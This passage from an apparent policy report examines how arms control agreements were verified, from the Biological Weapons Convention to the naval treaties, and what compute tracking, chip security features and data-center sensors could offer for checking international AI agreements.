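Much of this verification was also not strictly independent, because the parties did it themselves. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, about a quarter of the database. (Leklem and Maheshwari, working from the same data, count 33 agreements.) Of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, 58 rely on the parties to inspect each other. In agreements among many states, an international organization does the verifying in 47% of cases. If the United States and China ever verified a commitment about AI in the usual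 way, each would send inspectors into the other's facilities, where the trade-off between transparency and security is sharpest. Two-party treaties have also made it easier for states to rely on spying. Leklem and Maheshwari found ten clauses, all in two-party agreements, that forbid interference with national technical means, such as spy satellites.

### How strong the verification was

*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, came out of the same two-day sprint. It scores 31 agreements for verification intensity on a scale from 0 to 100, because simply calling a treaty "verified" doesn't distinguish occasional visits from resident inspectors. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Two others each have a weight of 1.5: whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or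 refuse them, and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

| Agreement | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | Cuts American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | Cuts American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons further | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Bans American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 53.74 |
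| Open Skies | Lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons worldwide | 18.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, so states tend to check dangerous weapons more closely. But there are large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scores 35 points lower than the INF Treaty even though biological weapons are among the most dangerous. Miars and colleagues think politics explains such cases better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and equal ability to demand inspections from each other, while negotiations among many states produced weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons.

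The team chose the weights itself, and changing them in its online tool shifts the ranking, so the decimals mean little. The score also measures what a treaty provides for, regardless of what inspectors found. The Biological Weapons Convention earns almost 19 points, although its members never agreed on a verification protocol. If the 31 agreements are the same ones in which Chennery and colleagues found verification mechanisms, the score also leaves out every agreement without verification, and the gap between high and low risk does not show which weapons escape checks entirely.

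### Technologies that resist verification

Technology may explain some of what politics does not. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, and describes each by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the military and civilian versions follow separate development paths, how armed forces deploy the technology, and how quickly a state could convert one version into the other. When it is low, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

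Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is high when the technology does many jobs and costs little to extend to new ones. Inspectors checking a highly integrated technology also see other weapons that use similar parts and other forces at the same bases. A technology with low integration is called niche.

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
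|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: the superpowers agreed on limits and checked them by satellite | Warships: the great powers agreed on limits in 1922 without inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive IAEA inspections | Space technology after 1970: talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". Inspections close enough to detect a violation there reveal too much, so few or no agreements are worth the risk. The two authors place five technologies in this zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology has produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems.

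Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the missiles sat in hardened silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on the first limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

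A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both conventional forces and shipping companies used satellites. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The last failure came while the United States and the Soviet Union were working out elaborate inspections for missiles, so bad relations between them can't fully explain it.

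This result calls for some caution, because Vaynman and Volpe rated each technology only as high or low, based on their own reading of the history, and because more than one thing changed between 1964 and the SALT agreements. Satellites improved, and the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in missiles. Vaynman and Volpe argue that neither change explains the result, citing American intelligence estimates that discuss the visible differences between the rockets at length.

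### Whether military AI is in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Any sign of a military purpose would be buried in source code, and a government that let inspectors read the code might expose many other military systems and commercial products.

This is a forecast from Vaynman and Volpe's theory, not one of their findings. Their 24 technologies exclude anything that only enables or improves weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They acknowledge that most of the excluded technologies would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. Including these technologies would have made the theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe left them out partly because states gain little from limiting them, so the lack of agreements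 may have nothing to do with verification.

General-purpose AI fits the description. A software change alone can move a model from office work to targeting, and extending it to another office or weapon takes little effort. An agreement to keep highly capable models out of the armed forces would therefore be in the dead zone.

A promise about coupling can be narrower. For example, a promise to keep human control over nuclear launch concerns a small, isolated set of military systems with no civilian version, so it looks fairly easy to verify on both of Vaynman and Volpe's measures. Yet it is hard to imagine a government letting a rival examine its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, which could help the rival disable its retaliatory force. The integration measure covers how widely a technology has spread but doesn't account for how much damage exposing a single secret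 can do.

Large data centers are the most likely exception for capability. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that developers train leading models on thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and that governments can control access to chips because they are physical objects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) also focuses on AI development that needs thousands of chips. Sites that are few, expensive and conspicuous somewhat resemble nuclear plants. Nuclear technology is niche, and inspectors visit the plants even though their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

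Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Governments could avoid telling these uses apart by limiting all very large training runs, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles and not just those with nuclear warheads, but they would then give up civilian benefits as well. Lamberth and Scharre add that a trained model needs far less compute to run than to train, and that it can leak or spread to users who adapt it cheaply. Watching data centers could therefore reveal something about a rival's capability but very little about its coupling.

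### Restraint without inspectors

Verified agreements are only one form of restraint. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to control weapons from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to New START, and counted an attempt as successful if states held back. Success depended on whether control was desirable and feasible. Control is desirable when a weapon's cruelty, or the instability it causes, outweighs its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armed forces can follow it, each side can tell whether the others are following it, and few countries have to agree.

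Arms control can work without formal inspections. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas had none, and both largely restrained armies on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the fear that an enemy would respond in kind, and find that an agreement's legal status made little difference. They say states must still have some way to observe compliance, and they think weapons that a state can develop in secret may need formal verification. Compliance is harder to observe with AI than with gas, because soldiers know when an enemy has used gas but cannot see whether a program chose a target.

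Vaynman and Volpe propose that, for technologies in the dead zone, states should regulate behavior instead of possession, even though states could then respond only after the damage is done. Lamberth and Scharre think this has some promise for autonomous ships, because anyone can watch how they behave near other vessels. They doubt it would work for AI in nuclear command and control, because a rival probably could not observe it.

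Vaynman and Volpe count anti-satellite weapons as a failure of arms control because the talks produced no treaty, while Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success because both superpowers canceled their programs in the 1980s without one. States may therefore limit a technology in the dead zone voluntarily even if they cannot reach a verified agreement on it. However, destructive anti-satellite tests scatter debris in orbit and are much easier to notice than a change in software.

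Rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others have a poor record in war. Limits on submarine attacks and on bombing cities collapsed, while most outright bans have held. Complicated rules worked in the American and Soviet missile treaties, but those limited what two countries could build or deploy in peacetime. The Shenzhen understanding seems closer to the rules that failed, since two of Bessent's three versions apply only to "major" actions or operations. A flat rule that AI may never launch a nuclear weapon would be clearer, and only the few nuclear-armed states would have to follow it.

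### Selection effects

None of these studies can show that verification causes compliance. States choose which agreements to verify, so verified and unverified agreements differ in ways that also affect whether states keep them (a selection effect). A government that no longer wants a weapon loses little by admitting inspectors, and it might have complied without them. Such governments may account for some of the 1990s peak, because the end of the Cold War left many states with weapons they had little use for.

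The bias can also run the other way, making verification look less effective than it is. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states need the most monitoring where cheating is most tempting. Inspectors would then work mainly on the hardest cases, and verified agreements might break down more often than unverified ones even if every inspection helped.

Comparing agreements on similar weapons does not settle whether inspections make a difference. Scharre and Lamberth rate both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", although only the chemical convention has inspections and the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological one on a large scale. That category is probably too broad to reveal any effect of inspections, and the weapons also differ in military value and in how easily a state can hide them.

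In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) used the 128 agreements to study ratification, the step by which a state makes its signature binding. They found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. That share was slightly lower where verification was more demanding, and they suggest that credible checks may build confidence instead of deterring states. But a government that feared inspections could have refused to sign or negotiated weaker inspections before signing, and neither would appear in the ratification figures. The Uppsala teams also did not measure whether states complied with the agreements.

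Records of failed negotiations help with this problem. Vaynman and Volpe included such failures, and Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, compiled a data set of every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, signed or not. These records still omit cases where nobody proposed an agreement because each side expected the other to refuse inspections. There may be many such cases with military AI.

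## Historical cases of pledges without inspection

The history of a single pledge can sometimes show why a government kept or broke its word, which counts of agreements can't. The Soviet Union built biological weapons in secret after promising not to, and the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Both cases support the thesis that promises nobody can check are dangerous. The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 show that insisting on checks also has drawbacks. Governments largely kept the limits on battleships between the world wars and the 1991 pledge to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, both without any inspectors, which counts against the thesis.

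### Biological weapons

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons program in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed a worldwide ban. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft would have banned research on such weapons and provided for on-site verification, but that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, therefore relied on each member to keep its pledge.

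At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated ever. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organization that was civilian in name only. At least seven or eight of the plants were kept ready for a major war with the United States, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

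Foreign governments could see little of this, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The US government first reported Soviet noncompliance to Congress in January 1984 but did not deliver a formal joint protest to Moscow until March 1990, after the director of a major Soviet facility had defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for about 15 years. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times over the next year or so. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the program and repeatedly denied that it existed.

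Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, admitted to the program in 1992, and his government agreed to open the defense ministry's biological facilities to visitors. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The US State Department (2025) still believes that Russia never dismantled the Soviet program and has an offensive one today. The department also has too little information to tell whether China eliminated a program that, by American estimates, lasted until at least the late 1980s. Both countries file the annual reports that members of the convention introduced in 1987 as a confidence-building measure. China has never mentioned a past offensive program in its reports, and Russia has consistently had "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research.

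The Soviet Union could not check American compliance either, and American intelligence made this worse. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After the American program ended, they used a double agent to suggest that it was continuing in secret, and the deception stopped only in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who contend that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same. In 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the convention. Both findings can be true if a false belief about American cheating made the Soviet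 violation larger but did not cause it.

The Soviet program shows that an unchecked promise can be worthless. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the thesis, because Western governments responded with protests and negotiations and no military crisis followed. It is also unclear whether inspections would have stopped the program. The Soviet leadership had just decided to expand it and would probably have refused to sign a treaty that let inspectors in, so the realistic alternative may have been no treaty.

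Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol to add verification. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not support it. In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and that the list kept changing. The ingredients of chemical weapons, by contrast, come from a limited number of recognizable plants that inspectors can visit regularly.

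Mahley said that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. He also raised the usual objection that inspections would put secrets at risk, including those of the American biodefense program, the largest that any participant had described. The draft protocol allowed facilities to protect sensitive information during a visit, but Mahley warned that using these protections could attract unfounded accusations.

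Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision to reject the protocol "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference broke off on its last day, as the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported. Members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022. By August 2026, more than fifty years after the convention was signed, they had agreed on most of a text about what future discussions of verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

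### Iraq, 1991–2003

After its defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Unlike the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, it received inspectors, from a United Nations commission called UNSCOM. But it refused them the access that might have settled whether it had disarmed.

Other governments had good reason to be suspicious. Baker notes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons before the war despite IAEA inspections, which concentrated on declared sites. After the war, it hid parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years. The hidden work came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

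Saddam's fear of espionage was also reasonable. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors most needed to see the places that his safety depended on. His palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them. The Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programs, also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

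Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Because Iraq was good at concealment, the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. Some analysts pointed out that Saddam might also be protecting himself, but this did not change the official view. The United States imposed sanctions, encouraged rebellion, carried out limited strikes and finally invaded in 2003.

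Iraq fits the thesis better than any other case here, with a suspicion it could not dispel, planning for the worst, and nearly every form of coercion. Specialists disagree about whether better inspections could have prevented the war. Debs and Monteiro argue that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that Washington would have been satisfied if enough inspectors had permanently watched every possible site, and that Iraq would have accepted them if their findings had posed no danger to the regime. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group carried out such a search at modest cost after the invasion.

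Coe and Vaynman are probably too confident in concluding that the war would not have happened without the transparency–security trade-off. The survey group worked in a country that American troops already occupied. And if the American government also had other reasons to remove Saddam, a clean report from inspectors might not have prevented the war.

### The test ban talks of 1963

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but they could also use those visits to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and that Washington wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures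 and treaty language. Later that year they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space. It left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. An example with invented figures shows why experts could not have chosen between them on scientific grounds. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous events a year, and inspectors visited some of them at random and always recognized a nuclear test on site. Three visits would have a 6% chance of catching a single secret test, and seven would have a 14% chance. A government that only wanted to make cheating risky might accept either number, especially if a cheater needed several tests to learn anything useful, but a government that insisted on discovering every test would reject both.

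Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification and argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. The detection limits of instruments and the difficulty of evasion narrow the range of reasonable positions. Politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to get the result they want.

The test ban debate included a dispute over cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that most favored a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters emphasized how hard the method would be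 to use and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for an acceptable risk of evasion followed from the science alone.

The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground until the early 1990s because they had failed to agree on checks. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until 1990, the year they signed a further protocol. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021), joint experiments changed both governments' views about what instruments could measure. About 300 sensor stations now monitor the world for nuclear explosions, but governments can still disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. Baker finds no clear violation of any test ban treaty, yet the State Department reports earlier American assessments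 that Russia has carried out nuclear weapons tests since 1996 without the notification that the 1974 treaty requires.

Daley expects the same argument over AI, and thinks it could become a cycle. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. AI may make the problem worse, since software that detects cheating in a rival's data can also find secrets there.

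### Battleships between the wars

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships. Shipyards usually built these ships in the open, so governments relied on spies and press reports instead of inspectors. In 1932 the British Admiralty advised that checking the number of ships or the size of their guns clearly did not require inspections. It acknowledged that espionage would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits but was not worried, because a "large excess would be readily detected". Nitze later applied essentially the same standard to nuclear treaties.

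As far as anyone can tell, governments kept the main limits fairly well. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaties with holding down naval competition until the mid-1930s, and find that the great powers spent less on large warships while continuing to arm in other ways. This does not prove exact compliance, since small excesses were hard to see. Good intelligence had made the promise believable, but Japan did not want to renew it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later.

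The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but never agreed on any. Factories that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. General-purpose AI is much more like these aircraft than like battleships.

Inspections could have solved this problem, as the Allies had shown by closely supervising German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. But Germany had lost a war and had little choice, as Iraq would in 1991. Britain refused to accept inspectors because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France saw the stocks, it would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. The United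 States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines. A state may therefore refuse inspections to hide that it is weaker than its rivals think. A government whose military AI works badly would have a similar reason to keep inspectors away.

### The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons (those for use on the battlefield or at sea) and take bombers off alert. He challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Gorbachev answered with his own pledges on October 5, and Bush and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes how Moscow and the closest American allies learned of Bush's plan only hours before he announced it.

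The pledges were not legally binding and had no provisions for exchanging data or verifying compliance. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, see this as trading durability for speed. Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a binding and verifiable treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, but the United States was not prepared to do so, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

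Some results were visible almost immediately. The day after Bush's speech, crews at all 11 bases of the US Strategic Air Command moved their bombers away from the alert areas. By evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert, according to Koch's 2012 study. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Reductions in stored warheads were much harder for the other side to confirm, because satellites cannot count warheads inside a bunker.

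The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* concludes that the United States and Russia withdrew most of their nonstrategic nuclear weapons from deployment and eliminated many of them. It gives an estimate of about 230 remaining American weapons, while expert estimates for Russia start at 1,000. Russia's compliance with its pledges to eliminate weapons is less certain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Debate Tactical Nuclear Arms* reports that a senior American official later questioned whether Russia had fulfilled them. The two governments argued about it, but the doubt did not lead to a military confrontation.

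Both countries had reasons to make these cuts anyway. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a study by the American military's Joint Staff that recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and prone to trouble, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. After the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, Bush also saw Soviet instability as a serious threat. Moscow needed the savings even more than Washington did, according to Sokov and Potter. The initiatives are therefore good evidence that an unchecked pledge can hold when cheating brings little benefit, but much weaker evidence about pledges a government is tempted to break.

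### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, especially for the gain from cheating:

| Case | Could others see a violation? | Gain from cheating | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very little until a defection in 1989 | Large in the eyes of Soviet leaders | Up to a year after an order to mass-produce | Soviet Union broke the promise; no war |
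| Iraq | Only with intrusive inspections | Large | Short, because Iraq kept its experts | Iraq suspended its programs; war followed |
| Underground nuclear tests | Partly, by seismograph | Moderate | Fairly long | No agreement in 1963 |
| Battleships | Yes, except for small excesses | Moderate | Years | Mostly kept until the mid-1930s |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Bombers on alert, but not stored warheads | Small | Long, because both sides kept long-range weapons | Mostly kept; doubts about Russia |

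Visibility made promises easier to keep, but it did not alone decide whether states kept them. American satellites could not count Russian warheads in a bunker or identify the contents of a Soviet fermenter. Yet Russia seems to have carried out much of its 1991 pledge, while the Soviet Union ignored the biological convention from the start. The two cases differed in how strong the temptation to cheat was. In 1991 both governments were giving up weapons they had less and less use for, whereas in 1971 Soviet leaders wanted to build new biological weapons with the latest methods of molecular genetics. This difference fits Coe and Vaynman's condition for a promise without monitoring. Iraq adds a danger that their basic model excludes, which is that a rival may punish a state for cheating that has already stopped.

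Extra time helps only if someone notices the violation. A battleship took years to build, and foreign governments could respond in that time because they knew about the ship. Western governments also had years to respond to the Soviet biological program, but for most of that time they knew too little to act.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch most resembles the 1991 initiatives, since a violation would be hard to detect but would gain leaders little. The Shenzhen understanding on major military actions is closer to the biological convention or the failed talks on aircraft. A violation would be just as hard to detect, but a commander might gain a real advantage from letting AI act faster than people can. Other states could also have less time to respond than in any of the historical cases. Soviet factories needed months to turn a hidden capability into a large arsenal,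 while a software change might take far less time.

US-Soviet relations are a better guide than Iraq to how the United States or China would act on its suspicions, because neither country could invade the other without unacceptable losses. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and also violated a later agreement on long-range missiles. Neither agreement collapsed, and the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while these disputes were unresolved. None of the five main cases produced a near miss of the kind the thesis predicts, and the invasion of Iraq was a deliberate decision.

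These five cases show that some unchecked promises hold and others fail, but not how often they fail. Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq and the naval treaties to test their theory, and historians probably pay more attention to dramatic failures than to pledges that governments quietly kept. But some governments may also have broken promises without anyone finding out. Much of what Iraq was hiding came to light only because of a family dispute, and Western governments confronted Moscow over its biological weapons only because a defector came forward.

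## What it would take to check AI capability

The naval treaties worked without inspectors because battleships were large, slow to build and hard to hide. Most researchers who study how a state could check a rival's AI capability focus on computing power for a similar reason. A large training run, in which chips adjust a model's internal values, needs buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide completely.

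### Why proposals start with compute

Techniques for understanding the inner workings of AI models are still too weak to prove much to another government, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board, a group of independent scientists, gives five reasons for checking compute instead, although examining a model would be more direct. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute. Outsiders can detect the hardware, and engineers can measure how much work it does. Governments can withhold chips from a developer, whereas anyone with access to data or an algorithm can copy it. The chip supply is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

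A record of compute shows how much calculation a developer has done, but not what the resulting model can do. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability if one developer had better methods or data.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide the task into three policy goals: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and ensuring that any test of a model is authentic. To find the chips, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips there and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to admit the inspectors. Chips could also be located by having them exchange signals with servers around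 the world and using the delay to estimate how far away they are. This would keep inspectors out of the building, but it probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. Few factories make the chips, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run across several sites, so no single site has to be conspicuous.

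### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six ways of checking large-scale AI work, called layers because each could catch violations that the others miss. Together the layers have to establish that declared work is what its owner claims, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centers exist. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

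| Layer | What it observes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The software and data that a chip ran | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Could fit existing chips; the analysis is an open problem |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of work | Could fit existing chips; sensors and trusted computers still needed |
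| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Ready to use; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Human sources, signals and computer networks | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Some also offer confidential computing, which isolates a calculation so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. A chip with such features could keep a log of its work for confidential analysis, giving inspectors a closer view than any other layer of verification. The difficulty is that China would have to trust security features designed by American companies, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list open, highly vetted designs as a research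 task, along with ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its design.

A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, which they do constantly during training. Both governments would vet the tap, which would compare the traffic with the work the owner had declared. Researchers still need a reliable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. The most ambitious versions put a secure processor next to each chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or limit which other chips it communicates with, and a sealed enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

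Analog sensors measure a data center's power use, which shows roughly how much computing it did. The owner declares what the computing was for, and inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust to check that the results match. If the declared work explains all the computing that the sensors recorded, none was left over for a secret training run. This method, called compute accounting, keeps inspectors away from most of the data, but they still need a way to recognize records that a state has designed to deceive them.

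The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. They also have the best historical record, since insiders exposed much of the secret weapons work in the Soviet Union and Iraq, though only after years. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violator would need and how loyal they would be.

Using several layers raises the chance of catching a violation. If, hypothetically, each layer had an independent 30% chance of catching one, all six together would catch it 88% of the time, while the three that rely on people would catch it 66% of the time. Real layers would not be fully independent, because a government that confined a project to a few loyal people would weaken the whistleblower program, the interviews and foreign spying all at once.

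### How close the technology is

Researchers disagree about how soon the technical layers could work between rivals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both the chip features and the separate devices until research progresses substantially.

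*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. It also assumes that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even this work in detail.

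Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues find that states could not verify compliance with rules about computing in data centers today, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would install simple, single-purpose devices in their data centers and build a separate data center that each side had checked for itself. Computers there could analyze sensitive records and release only the result. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years, because a drone moves around and its owner has strong reasons not to let a rival examine it.

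These four sources share contributors, so they agree more than independent ones would. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report. Members of all three teams took part in the roundtable that informed the UN brief. These contributors know the subject well, but a reader should not count their agreement as four separate findings.

There has been at least one practical demonstration. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that several organizations could inspect the same code and then run it on one another's private data without revealing that data, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A jointly checked data center would perform this kind of calculation. But the participants wanted the demonstration to work, whereas a hostile state might attack the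 hardware. The UN board warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand everything a state could do.

Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since inspectors allowed to enter a building and count chips do not need the chips to report anything. This makes verification possible sooner, but it brings back the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors also see and remember things unrelated to the agreement.

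### A worked case

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is about a fifth of the on-paper speed that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives for 8-bit calculations on the H100, a widely used chip from Nvidia. A run at the limit then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

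Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 45 megawatts. An installation of this size would be hard to hide from satellites, but the run would occupy only about 0.2% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025.

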